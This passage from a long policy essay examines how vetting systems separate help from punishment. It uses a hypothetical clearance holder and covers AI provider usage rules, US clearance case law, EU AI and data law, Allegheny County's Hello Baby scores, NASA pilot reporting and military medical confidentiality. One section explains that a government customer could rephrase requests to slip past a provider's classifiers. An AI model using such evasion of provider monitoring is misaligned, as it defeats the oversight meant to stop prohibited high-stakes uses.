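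Refusing every such request would block the counsellor as well as the spiteful manager. A model could instead write a summary that includes the facts in Pruitt's favour and notes what the file does not establish, which would be useful for either purpose but would not prevent misuse.

The trials in Wisconsin and Utah and the study in Allegheny County measured how people respond to scores, not whether they can infer what a score is for. A simple experiment could test this with people and models. Researchers would give each participant a file from one of two invented programmes, ask which programme it came from, and then reveal the outside evidence one item at a time. With identical files, participants should be right about half the time, so at that stage it would be more interesting to measure their confidence. After seeing five random outcomes from the example above, participants who answered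 "punitive" whenever they saw two or more removals would be right about 92 per cent of the time. Researchers could also add a false statement of purpose to some files to see how many participants believed it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Companies that supply AI models also set rules for such requests. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules that took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's latest rules followed on 20 November.

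Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "high-risk" areas in which a customer must have a person review an AI recommendation before acting on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the recommendation and the authority to change it. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI was involved. The list includes employment decisions, such as suspending or dismissing workers,, revoking professional licences, and recommending the outcome of an administrative case. It does not mention security clearances by name, but a recommendation to revoke Pruitt's would probably fall under at least one of these areas.

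Anthropic's high-risk requirements used to cover internal assessments of staff less clearly. The previous year's *Usage Policy update* limited them to outputs that reach consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. They now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including employment, essential government services and national security. Any national security use also needs OpenAI's approval.

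| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must review | A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation | A human, with no stated qualifications |
| Telling the person that AI was involved | Required | No equivalent rule for these decisions |
| Favourable decisions without review | Allowed for some insurance, healthcare and public benefit decisions, but not for jobs | No stated exemption |
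| Rating people | No trustworthiness scores without notice or consent | No evaluation of people by social behaviour or personal traits |
| Government customers | Contracts may change the restrictions | Partners may receive case-by-case exceptions |

Anthropic's exemptions from its review and disclosure requirements matter a good deal for clearance work. Internal summaries and analysis are exempt if they are not the final recommendation. A "package of evidence" that left out Pruitt's hospital bill could be exempt, even though it might decide her case in practice. Systems that apply a fixed rule without judging the individual are also exempt, so a model that only applied the Defense Department's electronic adjudication rules could presumably approve a clean case without review. If the model used its own judgment to recommend that Pruitt keep her job, a person would have to review the recommendation,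 even though it favours her.

Taken literally, OpenAI's ban on evaluating people by their behaviour or traits would rule out much of what adjudicators do, so an agency would probably need one of the exceptions OpenAI grants to specific partners. Anthropic's ban on trustworthiness scores is easier to satisfy because clearance applicants know the government is assessing them. However, they may not learn from a general notice about vetting that a model will score them.

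Most of these rules depend on the kind of decision or on what the customer does, which an auditor could check, but some depend on purpose. Both companies restrict software that infers emotions, with exceptions for medical or safety reasons (OpenAI's restriction covers workplaces and schools). A counsellor looking for employees at risk of suicide and a manager looking for reasons to discipline staff could submit the same messages and ask the same question. The policies permit the counsellor's request and not the manager's, but a reviewer could not tell from the wording alone who sent it.

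### What a provider can observe

How much a provider can check depends first on where the model runs. Anthropic monitors use of its products for violations, but Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that, according to a court filing, the company has no visibility into its technology and no way to shut it down once the Pentagon deploys it. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that in an earlier filing, Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy said staff could not read the prompts or data that military users enter. Updates would need the approval of the government and its cloud provider. Anthropic was disputing the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had an interest in showing that it could not interfere, but the filings are direct statements about what it can see.

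OpenAI says its Pentagon agreement gives it more control. The models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates, including classifiers (software that sorts uses into permitted and prohibited). Some OpenAI staff also have security clearances and work with the government. The company says these arrangements let it check independently that nobody crosses its "red lines", one of which prohibits high-stakes automated decisions.

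The contract is narrower than that red line. It prohibits the system from taking over high-stakes decisions for which existing law or Pentagon policy requires a human. This clause would not add that requirement where neither imposes it, as with the electronic approval of clean clearance cases.

Through cloud access, OpenAI could see that an agency was asking a model to rate thousands of employees, or that it always asked for reasons to remove them. But a customer who expected monitoring could rephrase the instructions. OpenAI also couldn't see what happens after the model answers. An official might read Pruitt's summary for an hour or approve it in three seconds, and the model's output would be the same. To find out whether anyone told her about the AI or let her return to work, OpenAI or Anthropic would need a random sample of the agency's case records, which an agency that handles secrets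 may be reluctant to provide.

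## How law separates protection from punishment

A court can order an agency to hand over records that neither Joan Pruitt's analyst nor an AI company could see. American judges also have a test for telling punishment from regulation, but they rarely get to apply it to clearances because the Supreme Court has left most clearance decisions to the executive.

### Seven questions about a sanction

The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kennedy v. Mendoza-Martinez* (1963). A 1944 law automatically took citizenship, without a hearing, from Americans who left the country or stayed abroad to avoid military service in wartime. Francisco Mendoza-Martinez had gone to Mexico to avoid the draft, and he had already served a prison sentence for it when the government tried to deport him as a foreigner. The Court ruled that Congress had used the loss of citizenship as a punishment, so the government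 could not impose it without the safeguards of a criminal trial.

The judgment lists seven factors. The table turns them into questions and applies them to a thirty-day suspension of Pruitt's clearance over her $18,000 debt.

| Question | Pruitt's suspension |
|---|---|
| Does the sanction restrain or disable the person? | Partly. She can't do her present job, but she can take another. |
| Has history treated it as a punishment? | Probably not. Courts usually distinguish withdrawing a privilege from punishing someone. |
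| Does it require a guilty state of mind? | No. A debt from a hospital bill can be enough. |
| Does it serve retribution or deterrence? | It may deter other employees from running up debts, but so do many civil rules. |
| Is the behaviour already a crime? | No. |
| Could it serve some other purpose? | Yes. It keeps secrets away from someone under financial pressure. |
| Is it excessive for that purpose? | Not if it ends when she agrees to a repayment plan. |

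Nearly every answer points towards regulation, and a later case makes that result even more likely. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), a regulator had fined three bankers and barred them from banking, and prosecutors then charged them over the same conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court said that judges must first ask whether the legislature meant the penalty to be civil or criminal, and then turn to the seven factors. Judges need very clear proof to override a civil label. The Court held that neither the fines nor the ban was a criminal punishment, and losing a clearance is much like the ban.

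In *Hudson* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court also abandoned a test that would have suited Pruitt better. That test, from 1989, asked mainly whether a penalty was grossly disproportionate to the harm the person had caused, and the Court decided that this gave one factor too much weight. If an agency permanently revoked Pruitt's clearance over a debt she was already repaying, the revocation would restrict her far more than the risk requires, but a court could still call it regulatory.

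The seven questions also apply to the law that authorises a sanction, as written, not to the official who uses it. If a commander suspends Pruitt out of spite under an ordinary rule, the rule still counts as regulation rather than punishment. She would have to bring a different claim, such as retaliation or discrimination.

### Why clearance decisions escape review

Executive Order 10865, which President Eisenhower signed in 1960, describes a clearance denial in non-punitive terms. It covers contractors' employees such as Pruitt and states that an adverse decision shall "in no sense be a determination as to the loyalty of the applicant". This wording protects her reputation, because a future employer should not read the denial as an accusation. It also makes it harder for her to argue that the government has punished her. In return, the order gives her written reasons, a hearing and an opportunity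 to cross-examine witnesses before the loss of her clearance becomes final.

The bigger obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a naval base in Washington State after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, but the Supreme Court ruled that the Board could not review the reasons for the refusal. A clearance decision predicts what a person might do, perhaps under pressure, and the Court thought outsiders could not judge whether the agency should have been confident in its prediction. The Board could still check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed its own procedures.

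*Egan* also let the agency decide how much error to accept in such predictions, so in effect the agency chooses its own cut-off. It could suspend everyone with a 3 per cent chance of a serious problem, and a court that follows *Egan* would not ask whether 3 per cent was too low.

Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that officials have stretched the case. It concerned what Congress had meant in a statute, but the Court's opinion also discussed the President's constitutional powers, and officials have since cited it to claim almost unchecked authority. Lower courts have extended it too. In a 2014 opinion, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described two earlier cases in which it had refused to hear discrimination claims from applicants who failed to get a clearance. In 2024 it held in *Lee* that courts also could not review constitutional challenges to the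 substance of a clearance decision, at least unless Congress restricted the executive's discretion.

The same appeals court has left room for two kinds of claim. In 1993 it agreed to consider whether questions in the vetting process violated employees' constitutional rights, because that claim concerned how the government gathered information rather than what it concluded. In 2012 it ruled that *Egan* protects the decisions of trained security staff, but not a colleague who sets off a review with information they know to be false. Pruitt might therefore have a case if a supervisor invented her missed shift because of her race or sex, but her chances would be much worse if the supervisor reported a real one for the same reason.

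Since 2014, Congress has barred agencies by statute from withdrawing a clearance in reprisal for lawful whistleblowing. Appeals can go to inspectors general, but the statute doesn't let employees sue over the merits of the decision. It also does little for someone who has simply criticised the government in public. In 2018, President Trump announced that he had revoked the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director and outspoken critic. Goldberg recalls in the *Yale Law Journal* that commentators thought even this obvious retaliation was within Trump's power.

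### Clearances withdrawn from lawyers and officials

That assumption was tested in 2025. After winning the 2024 election, Trump said there were many law firms "that we're going to be going after", according to a ruling for the firm WilmerHale by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). In February he ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who brought two criminal cases against him. Orders against Perkins Coie and other firms followed in March, and these also threatened the firms' access to government buildings and their clients' government contracts.

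Four firms sued over the orders against them, and all four won. The first ruling on the merits came from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), in which Judge Beryl Howell wrote that no previous president had issued orders like these. In June, Judge Loren AliKhan ruled that the order against Susman Godfrey was illegal retaliation, The Texas Lawbook reported.

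Mark Zaid's case raises the clearance question more directly. Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, had held a clearance for more than twenty years. In a memorandum of 22 March 2025, the president told agencies to revoke his clearance and those of 14 other people, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*. The agencies did so without giving Zaid reasons or a chance to reply.

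To prove retaliation, Zaid had to show that the Constitution protected his conduct, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from repeating it, and that his conduct had caused the response. The government hardly disputed the first two points. On the third, Judge Amir Ali had unusually good evidence, which he set out in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025).

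In 2019 Zaid represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump showed Zaid's photograph at a rally, called him a "sleazeball" and later suggested that someone should sue him, perhaps for treason. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later journalists reported that Trump planned to revoke his clearance. The Director of National Intelligence announced the revocation on social media and agreed in an interview that the recent revocations had been "fun". Ali concluded that Zaid lost his clearance solely because he had represented clients opposed to the government.

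The judge relied on public statements, timing and the procedures that the agencies had skipped. None of this evidence came from a security file. An analyst would need the same kinds of evidence to learn what Pruitt's score is for.

The government mainly argued that *Egan* prevented the court from considering the matter at all. Ali replied that *Egan* protects an individual assessment of a person's security risk, and nobody had made one. The government said the memorandum was itself such an assessment, but its text mentions only the "national interest", not national security. The government also suggested that the aim might have been to protect classified information. Ali found this not credible because that aim wasn't in the memorandum.

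He decided that Zaid would probably win on freedom of speech, due process and his clients' right to choose their lawyer. The due process claim depended on both a change in Zaid's status and damage to his reputation. Zaid could no longer do much of his legal work, and the government had publicly said that the people losing their clearances had "abused public trust for political purposes". Pruitt would struggle to make that claim, since agencies normally revoke clearances without telling the public.

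Zaid also claimed that the loss of his clearance violated the Constitution's ban on *bills of attainder*, laws that punish a named person without a trial. The government argued that losing a clearance can never be a punishment. Ali accepted that it generally isn't, but said the circumstances can make it one. If a measure has no apparent legitimate purpose, a court may reasonably conclude that punishment was the aim. Ali did not finally decide the claim, ruling only that Zaid had alleged enough to pursue it. Even so, he came closer than the Supreme Court did in *Mendoza-Martinez* to asking why an official acted, and so whether the same exclusion is protective in one case and punitive in another.

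### The appeal and its limits

Ali's order protects only Zaid, and it lets the government revoke his clearance again for independent reasons through the ordinary process. In January 2026 the administration said it would obey the order while it appealed, but did not rule out trying to revoke the clearance again, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. Zaid got his access back that month.

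On 2 March the government told the appeals court that it would drop the law firm cases, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026) covers all four firms. The government's case is probably strongest on clearances, because *Egan* offers no obvious defence for keeping lawyers out of public buildings.

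Three appeals judges heard the cases together on 14 May. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that the government's lawyer said courts could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, including the holder's race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. He also argued that existing orders on procedure do not bind the President, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). Paul Clement, for the law firms, contrasted the President's "blunderbuss" approach with the 13-step analysis officials usually carry out.

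The judges pressed the government on the difference between national interest and national security. The phrase "national interest" helps the government slightly more than the lower courts recognized, because the 1960 order also describes an adverse clearance decision as one made "in terms of the national interest". But the order uses that phrase for a decision reached after a statement of reasons and a hearing, and Zaid had neither.

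The government has a serious argument. A critic can also be a security risk, and officials might hesitate to exclude such a person if every revocation could lead to a trial about the officials' motives. The evidence may also be too secret to show in court. However, the district court's approach already meets much of this concern because it does not disturb any decision that follows from a genuine individual assessment.

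That is also its main weakness as a protection for Pruitt. An official who wanted to punish her could say nothing in public, open an ordinary review and cite her debt. The file would contain an individual assessment, and a court would probably refuse to examine the motive behind it. Courts can review retaliation much more easily when officials skip the usual steps.

A newer dispute falls between these two situations. On 7 August 2026 a Pentagon spokesperson announced on social media that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, had lost his clearance for disclosing classified information about Air Force One. Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026) reports that Kendall denies it and suspects that the real reason was his criticism of the administration. Zaid, who represents him, said Kendall had received no statement of reasons or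 explanation of what he had supposedly disclosed. Kendall can point to missing procedure, as Zaid can, but he faces a specific security allegation and Zaid did not, so the government has a better argument that it assessed Kendall individually.

Zaid plans to include Kendall in a larger lawsuit by people whose clearances the administration has revoked. In the *Reilly v. Bondi* Amended Complaint (2025), a woman who lost her FBI clearance alleges that the bureau has long used the clearance process to enforce ideological conformity. No court had tested that allegation when she made it.

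### Emotion recognition at work

European law sometimes makes an AI system's legality depend on its purpose. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. European Commission guidance ties this exception to conditions an inspector could check, so that an employer can't qualify merely by saying it wants to help staff.

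In the guidance, "medical" means treatment, such as the use of a certified medical device. It excludes general stress monitoring and software for detecting burnout or depression in employees. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud doesn't count. The employer must also show that the system is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work, and must not reuse the data for another purpose.

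Suppose Pruitt worked at a civilian airport in Europe, and her employer analysed voices on staff phone calls to find depressed employees and offer them counselling. The guidance would treat this as illegal, even though its purpose is support. That seems a real loss if the counselling is good. The argument for accepting that loss is that employees can't easily refuse their employer, and an inspector would find it very hard to tell this system from one meant to find depressed employees and dismiss them.

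The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm, so it does not apply to software that looks for sadness in the wording of emails. The Act treats tiredness and pain as physical states rather than emotions, so the ban does not stop an airline from using a system that detects a drowsy pilot. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European agency that decides on clearances could therefore use methods that are illegal for the airport, unless national law forbids it. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's courts could read the exception differently.

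### Rules on reusing information

*Purpose limitation*, a principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs data rather than software. An organisation must state a specific purpose when it collects personal data and may not later use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, it considers how closely the original and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist.

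If the airport's managers wanted to use Pruitt's counselling notes to decide whether to dismiss her, almost every consideration would count against allowing it. She gave the information in confidence, it concerns her health and she could lose her job. But a national law can authorise an otherwise incompatible use if it is necessary and proportionate for aims such as public security. The GDPR also doesn't cover national security activities.

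Under the US Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency generally needs a person's written consent to disclose their record. One exception is a *routine use*, which must be announced publicly beforehand and be compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the record.

Courts disagree about what makes two purposes "compatible." In a 1989 case, Navy investigators had sent a report on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the immigration service. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that compatible purposes must converge to a meaningful degree, and found that these did not. In 1993 the D.C. appeals court accepted a looser test, under which purposes are compatible if they can exist together without conflict. Helping Pruitt with her debt and deciding whether she is a security risk would have trouble passing the first test but might well pass the second.

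The exception for sharing within an agency may matter more in Pruitt's case. It lets officials see a record if they need it for their work, whether or not the purposes are compatible. If the agency itself holds the counsellor's notes, a security officer could argue that they need the notes to assess her. The Privacy Act alone would not protect the notes, though rules on medical confidentiality might. Other statutes can also require agencies to share data, as the transfer of Medicaid records to immigration enforcement showed.

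### When a person has to take part

Whether the rules on human review apply depends mostly on how much a decision relies on a machine. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

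An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to.

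Under the ruling, what a reviewer does matters, not just whether there is one. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Other cases will be harder to judge because, as the Wisconsin bail trial showed, reviewers often agree with a score without relying on it.

Article 14 of the AI Act sets more detailed requirements for the quality of review. People who oversee high-risk systems, including many used to hire, promote or dismiss staff, must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, and interpret and override its output. Employers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending package known as the digital omnibus moves the date to 2 December 2027 for such systems, and to August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated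 products, such as medical devices.

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under it, AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards for such systems, including testing, an impact assessment, trained operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. Officials can waive a requirement if, for example, it would seriously obstruct a critical operation.

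A score that decided whether Pruitt kept her clearance would seem to meet this definition, but the memorandum exempts AI in national security systems. It isn't obvious whether vetting software counts as such a system, because the legal definition includes systems critical to military or intelligence missions but excludes routine administrative applications such as personnel management. An agency could describe continuous vetting either way, and if it chose the exemption, Pruitt would probably struggle to find out.

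### Who has to know the purpose

None of these rules clearly requires the person reviewing Pruitt's alert to know whether it will lead to help or exclusion.

| Rule | Who must establish the purpose | What the reviewer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion-recognition exception | The employer or supplier relying on it | Nothing specific |
| GDPR purpose limitation | The organisation using the data | Nothing specific |
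| Privacy Act routine use | The agency disclosing the record | Nothing specific |
| GDPR Article 22 | Nobody, under this article | Enough to reconsider the decision |
| AI Act Article 14 | The system's maker, who states its intended purpose | How the system works and where it fails |
| M-25-21 | The agency, in its impact assessment | How to interpret and act on the output |

The AI Act comes closest. It requires the maker of a high-risk system to state the intended purpose in the instructions, so an overseer who reads them will learn, for instance, that the software evaluates employees' reliability. But the employer may have a different purpose in using it.

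Pruitt has a stronger right than her analyst to be told what her information will be used for. Under the Privacy Act, an agency that asks her for information must tell her the main purposes for which it will use her answers, and the GDPR has a similar rule. An analyst could learn something from the notice she received. The notice might not cover her debt, though, because the Privacy Act's duty applies when the agency asks her for information, and the debt was found through a credit check.

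## Institutional designs that keep help and exclusion apart

The law may let an agency show an adjudicator what Joan Pruitt tells a counsellor, but the agency can make this hard with a separation rule covering data, staff, timing or the power to act. It can store the counsellor's notes where the adjudicator cannot open them, give the two jobs to people with different bosses, give the counsellor time to help before anyone else hears of the problem, or make sure that whoever holds the notes has no power over Pruitt's clearance. How well the rule protects her also depends on its exceptions, who can change it and whether anyone checks that staff obey it.

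### A risk score for the families of newborns

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, already used a risk score at its child-welfare hotline when it launched Hello Baby, a voluntary programme for parents of newborns, in September 2020. Between 2009 and 2016, almost 80 per cent of the county's deaths and near-deaths from child abuse and neglect involved children under three, according to the *Hello Baby Update* (2023) from its Department of Human Services. In about half of these cases nobody had reported the family beforehand, so no decision at the hotline could have helped.

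Unless the parents opt out, software scores each family from 1 to 20 on the risk that a court will remove the child from home before the age of three. Lysy's *Hello Baby* describes a model with 59 inputs, including the baby's weight, the mother's age and earlier reports to child welfare. Families that score 19 or 20 are in the Priority tier, where a social worker or family coach offers help with needs such as rent, childcare and treatment. A neighbourhood family centre contacts families that score 17 or 18, and everyone else can use a helpline and a texting service.

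Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* reports that about 20 per cent of the families the first version of the model rated in the riskiest 5 per cent of births, about 650 a year, would later have a child removed. About 520 would not. A needless offer of nappies would hardly harm those 520 families, but a needless investigation could, so it matters who can see the list.

The county has promised that parents can opt out by postcard, phone or website before the software runs, usually four to six weeks after the birth. It has also promised that the organisations providing help will receive names without scores, and that child welfare staff will never see the scores. Under the same promises, the county will not use the scores for "any child welfare purpose", and nobody will report a family simply for declining help.

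### What the ethics reviewers doubted

The county commissioned two ethics reviews before the launch. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families*, warned of function creep and pointed out that deleting scores offers limited protection. Anyone with a copy of the model and the family's records can recalculate the score, and the county has good reasons to keep both.

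Veale therefore recommended a public pledge, as legally binding as possible, that outsiders could enforce and the county could not change without announcing the change. Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) referred this recommendation to a local task force on algorithms. In its answers to the public, the department went further and pledged to use the model only for voluntary support "as described here and updated over time". The pledge is public, but it names nobody who could enforce it, and the phrase "updated over time" leaves the county free to revise it.

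In *Hello Baby Ethical Review*, Daro (2019) questioned the opt-out. She wrote that assuming consent is appropriate only if the risk is minimal and asking for written consent is impractical. The county replied that running the model "commits clients to nothing", since parents can still refuse the services. They can, but a parent may also object to the county combining her jail, homelessness and child welfare records into a score. A mother who overlooks a postcard a few weeks after giving birth has not really agreed to that.

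Daro was more concerned about the home visitors, who must by law report suspected abuse, than about the score itself, which she did not think added surveillance. A visitor who knows that a family is high-risk may be less forgiving of a messy kitchen, or more suspicious if the parents drop out. The county answered that it would train staff to distinguish poverty from neglect, and cited research that found such effects trivial.

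### Gaps in the separation

Allegheny County tells parents that it will not keep the information on file, electronically or on paper. But in its reply to the reviewers, the county's DHS wrote that it would permanently maintain databases on everyone it had scored, for research and validation, with access only for analysts. Keeping scores is defensible, because nobody can check a model for bias without them, but it contradicts what the county told parents.

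Referrals have a similar problem. In a guide by Allegheny County DHS (2020), outreach staff tell parents that staff see only names and contact details. But under Allegheny County DHS's *Child Welfare Status and Hello Baby Involvement* (2020), Healthy Start, which serves the highest-risk families, can see their child welfare history as soon as a referral arrives. Some community members had asked that staff hear a family's own story first, but the county decided that knowing the history would help staff engage with families.

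Information can also pass from Hello Baby to child welfare. If somebody reports a family that is already in the Priority tier, the child welfare caseworker can see in a shared system that the family takes part in Hello Baby and can ask its staff about the family. Families may refuse to let the two teams work together, but the policy does not make clear whether a refusal also blocks this inquiry. The caseworker never sees a score of 20 but may guess it from the kind of help the family receives. The county responds that hospitals and other organisations also refer families, so taking part does not prove a high score.

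The bar on using the score may therefore protect families less than it appears to. But investigators have less reason to want the score than one might expect, because the hotline has its own model. They might be more interested in what the visitor knows about the family, which the separation covers only partly.

*Cutting through the spin about predictive analytics in child welfare* (2022), by NCCPR, an advocacy group that strongly opposes such models, predicts how the rest of the separation will fail. In its scenario, a child dies, somebody leaks the father's high score, and a caseworker says on television that she would have acted if she had known. Legislators then demand that the county share everything. This is speculation, but officials do tend to rewrite such rules at moments like this. The same department runs Hello Baby and child protection, so one director could order the change.

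The state had some outside control over the first model because it supplied birth records for this purpose only. In late 2023 the county introduced a second model for hospital referrals that needs no birth records. The second model lets staff offer help sooner, but the county doesn't need the state's permission to use it.

### Did Hello Baby help?

Many parents fear that asking for help will bring an investigation. One mother described in the county's 2023 update told hospital staff that she was short of food and childcare, then wondered whether she had said too much and might lose her children. She later accepted help with depression, rent and beds for her children.

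Most eligible families have not become closely involved. *Hello Baby* (Lery and Benatar, 2026) reports that outreach staff had reached 79 per cent of Priority families by 2023. Of the families reached, 41 per cent enrolled, and 36 per cent of those who enrolled went on to use more of the services. If these percentages apply in sequence, about 12 of every 100 Priority families became closely involved.

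Help also tended to come later than investigation. Allegheny County's *Hello Baby* (2024) includes 495 families in the highest-risk tier with babies born in 2021. The first recorded event after the birth was an investigation for 177 of them and contact with the Hello Baby programme for only 115. Across all risk levels, the median wait was 13.5 days when the first event was an investigation and 28 days when it was contact with the programme. Priority services covered only part of the county at the time, so the balance may have improved since.

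The outcome evaluation is encouraging but not conclusive. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in *Hello Baby*, compared children born after the launch with those born in earlier years. Investigations fell, as did investigations that confirmed maltreatment, and neither fall is likely to be due to chance. The researchers found no effect on foster placements, the outcome the model predicts.

The comparison has no control group, and the programme began during the pandemic, which changed how often families met the professionals who report abuse. The programme also closely involved so few of the families at highest risk that it is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Allegheny County DHS (2020) planned a randomised trial in its grant application, which would have resolved much of this uncertainty. Veale objected that the trial would withhold help from about 110 high-risk babies a year.

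The results are evidence against the fear that home visits would lead to a wave of new investigations, although a countywide fall could hide a rise among enrolled families. They do not show whether the separation holds, because the evaluators measured outreach, services and contact with child protection, not who saw each family's tier. The county promised to audit that access.

### Aviation reports that go to NASA

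In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach to Dulles Airport. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived, but only United's pilots had received a warning. The FAA set up a national system for reporting such incidents in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

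A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the account and may phone the pilot with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it to the pilot as proof of the report. They remove identifying details from the account before adding it to a database that anyone can search. The FAA learns about problems such as a confusing chart or a badly placed switch without learning who made the mistake.

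FAA regulations bar the agency from using reports made to NASA, or anything derived from them, to punish a pilot. If the FAA learns of the same mistake from radar or a controller, it can record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days, had not acted deliberately and had no other violation in the previous five years. Under a similar arrangement, a credit check could still reveal Pruitt's debt, but telling a counsellor promptly would protect her from suspension.

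The exceptions are narrow, and pilots know them in advance. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to accident investigators, with names attached, and the FAA receives both. Pilots also lose the waiver if the event shows they are not qualified or competent to fly.

A related rule covers recordings of ordinary flights, which many airlines routinely analyse to find problems such as landings that are too fast. Since 2001 the FAA has promised not to use data from FAA-approved programmes in enforcement against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. At many airlines only a "gatekeeper", often from the pilots' union, can link a recording to a crew. The FAA's promise does not bind the employer, so protection from dismissal depends on the airline's agreement with its pilots.

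The FAA can change these regulations only through a public process, which makes them harder to abandon than Allegheny County's pledge. The waiver of penalties is more fragile because it rests on FAA policy, and the FAA also pays for the system that NASA runs. Still, the arrangement has lasted half a century. NASA says it has received more than two million reports and has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The number of reports is good evidence that pilots trust the system, although some report mainly to qualify for the waiver. Nobody knows how many accidents the reports have prevented.

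An agency could not copy this design unchanged for depression or debt. NASA can remove a pilot's name because an altitude mistake is over, and the FAA can correct a chart without knowing who misread it, but a counsellor who removes Pruitt's name from a report about her depression can no longer help her. The ten-day limit makes little sense for an illness that has no clear beginning. The exception for pilots who lack competence also excludes cases where the problem lies with the person and may last.

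Anonymous reports could still help an agency fix the conditions that make people ill or careless. If forty technicians reported mistakes after double shifts, managers could change the rota without knowing their names.

### Doctors who answer to commanders

A soldier's doctor has obligations to both the patient and the army. American privacy law lets military doctors disclose the information commanders need for the mission, which could cover almost anything about a soldier's health. A Defense Department instruction first issued in 2011 narrows this for mental health: clinicians must start from the presumption that they will not tell a commander when someone seeks care.

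The main exceptions are a serious risk of harm to the patient, to other people or to a specific mission. Clinicians must also notify the commander when a patient enters hospital or a formal programme for substance abuse, has an acute condition that interferes with duty, or is undergoing an evaluation the commander ordered. A senior clinician can approve notification in other special cases. Even then, the clinician should disclose only the minimum necessary. This may mean sharing the diagnosis, the planned treatment, any limits on duty and how the unit can help, but leaving out what the patient said about a marriage or a childhood.

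The instruction lists people in the nuclear weapons programme and other especially sensitive jobs as a further exception, so they have much less privacy. The military has an obvious reason for this, but it means that people whose hidden illness could do the most damage also have the most to lose by mentioning it.

The exceptions also depend heavily on judgement. Two careful clinicians could disagree about whether a sleepless mechanic poses a "serious" risk to a mission, and the mechanic cannot know beforehand which one will be on duty. The Defense Department can also revise the instruction, so the promise lasts only as long as the department supports it.

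The conflict is sharpest when the same clinician treats a person and certifies them as fit. A flight surgeon, a military doctor who looks after aircrew, may be the first person a pilot would tell about panic attacks and also the person who must ground that pilot. The surgeon can treat the panic attacks only if the pilot reports them, but cannot then honestly ignore them when the next certificate is due.

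The military could have a therapist treat the pilot and a flight surgeon decide whether the pilot is fit to fly. With consent or under one of the exceptions, the therapist would send the surgeon a short statement such as "fit", "fit with limits" or "not fit until reviewed". The surgeon would not read the therapy notes. The drawback is that a surgeon who relies on one line knows much less than a therapist who has seen the pilot for months. A ship or a remote base may also have only one doctor.

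Chaplains come closest to separating help from exclusion completely. American military chaplains keep confidences even when someone may be in danger, and they cannot certify anyone. They can listen and persuade but cannot prescribe medicine, and a chaplain who fails to persuade a dangerous person to get help may be unable to warn anybody.

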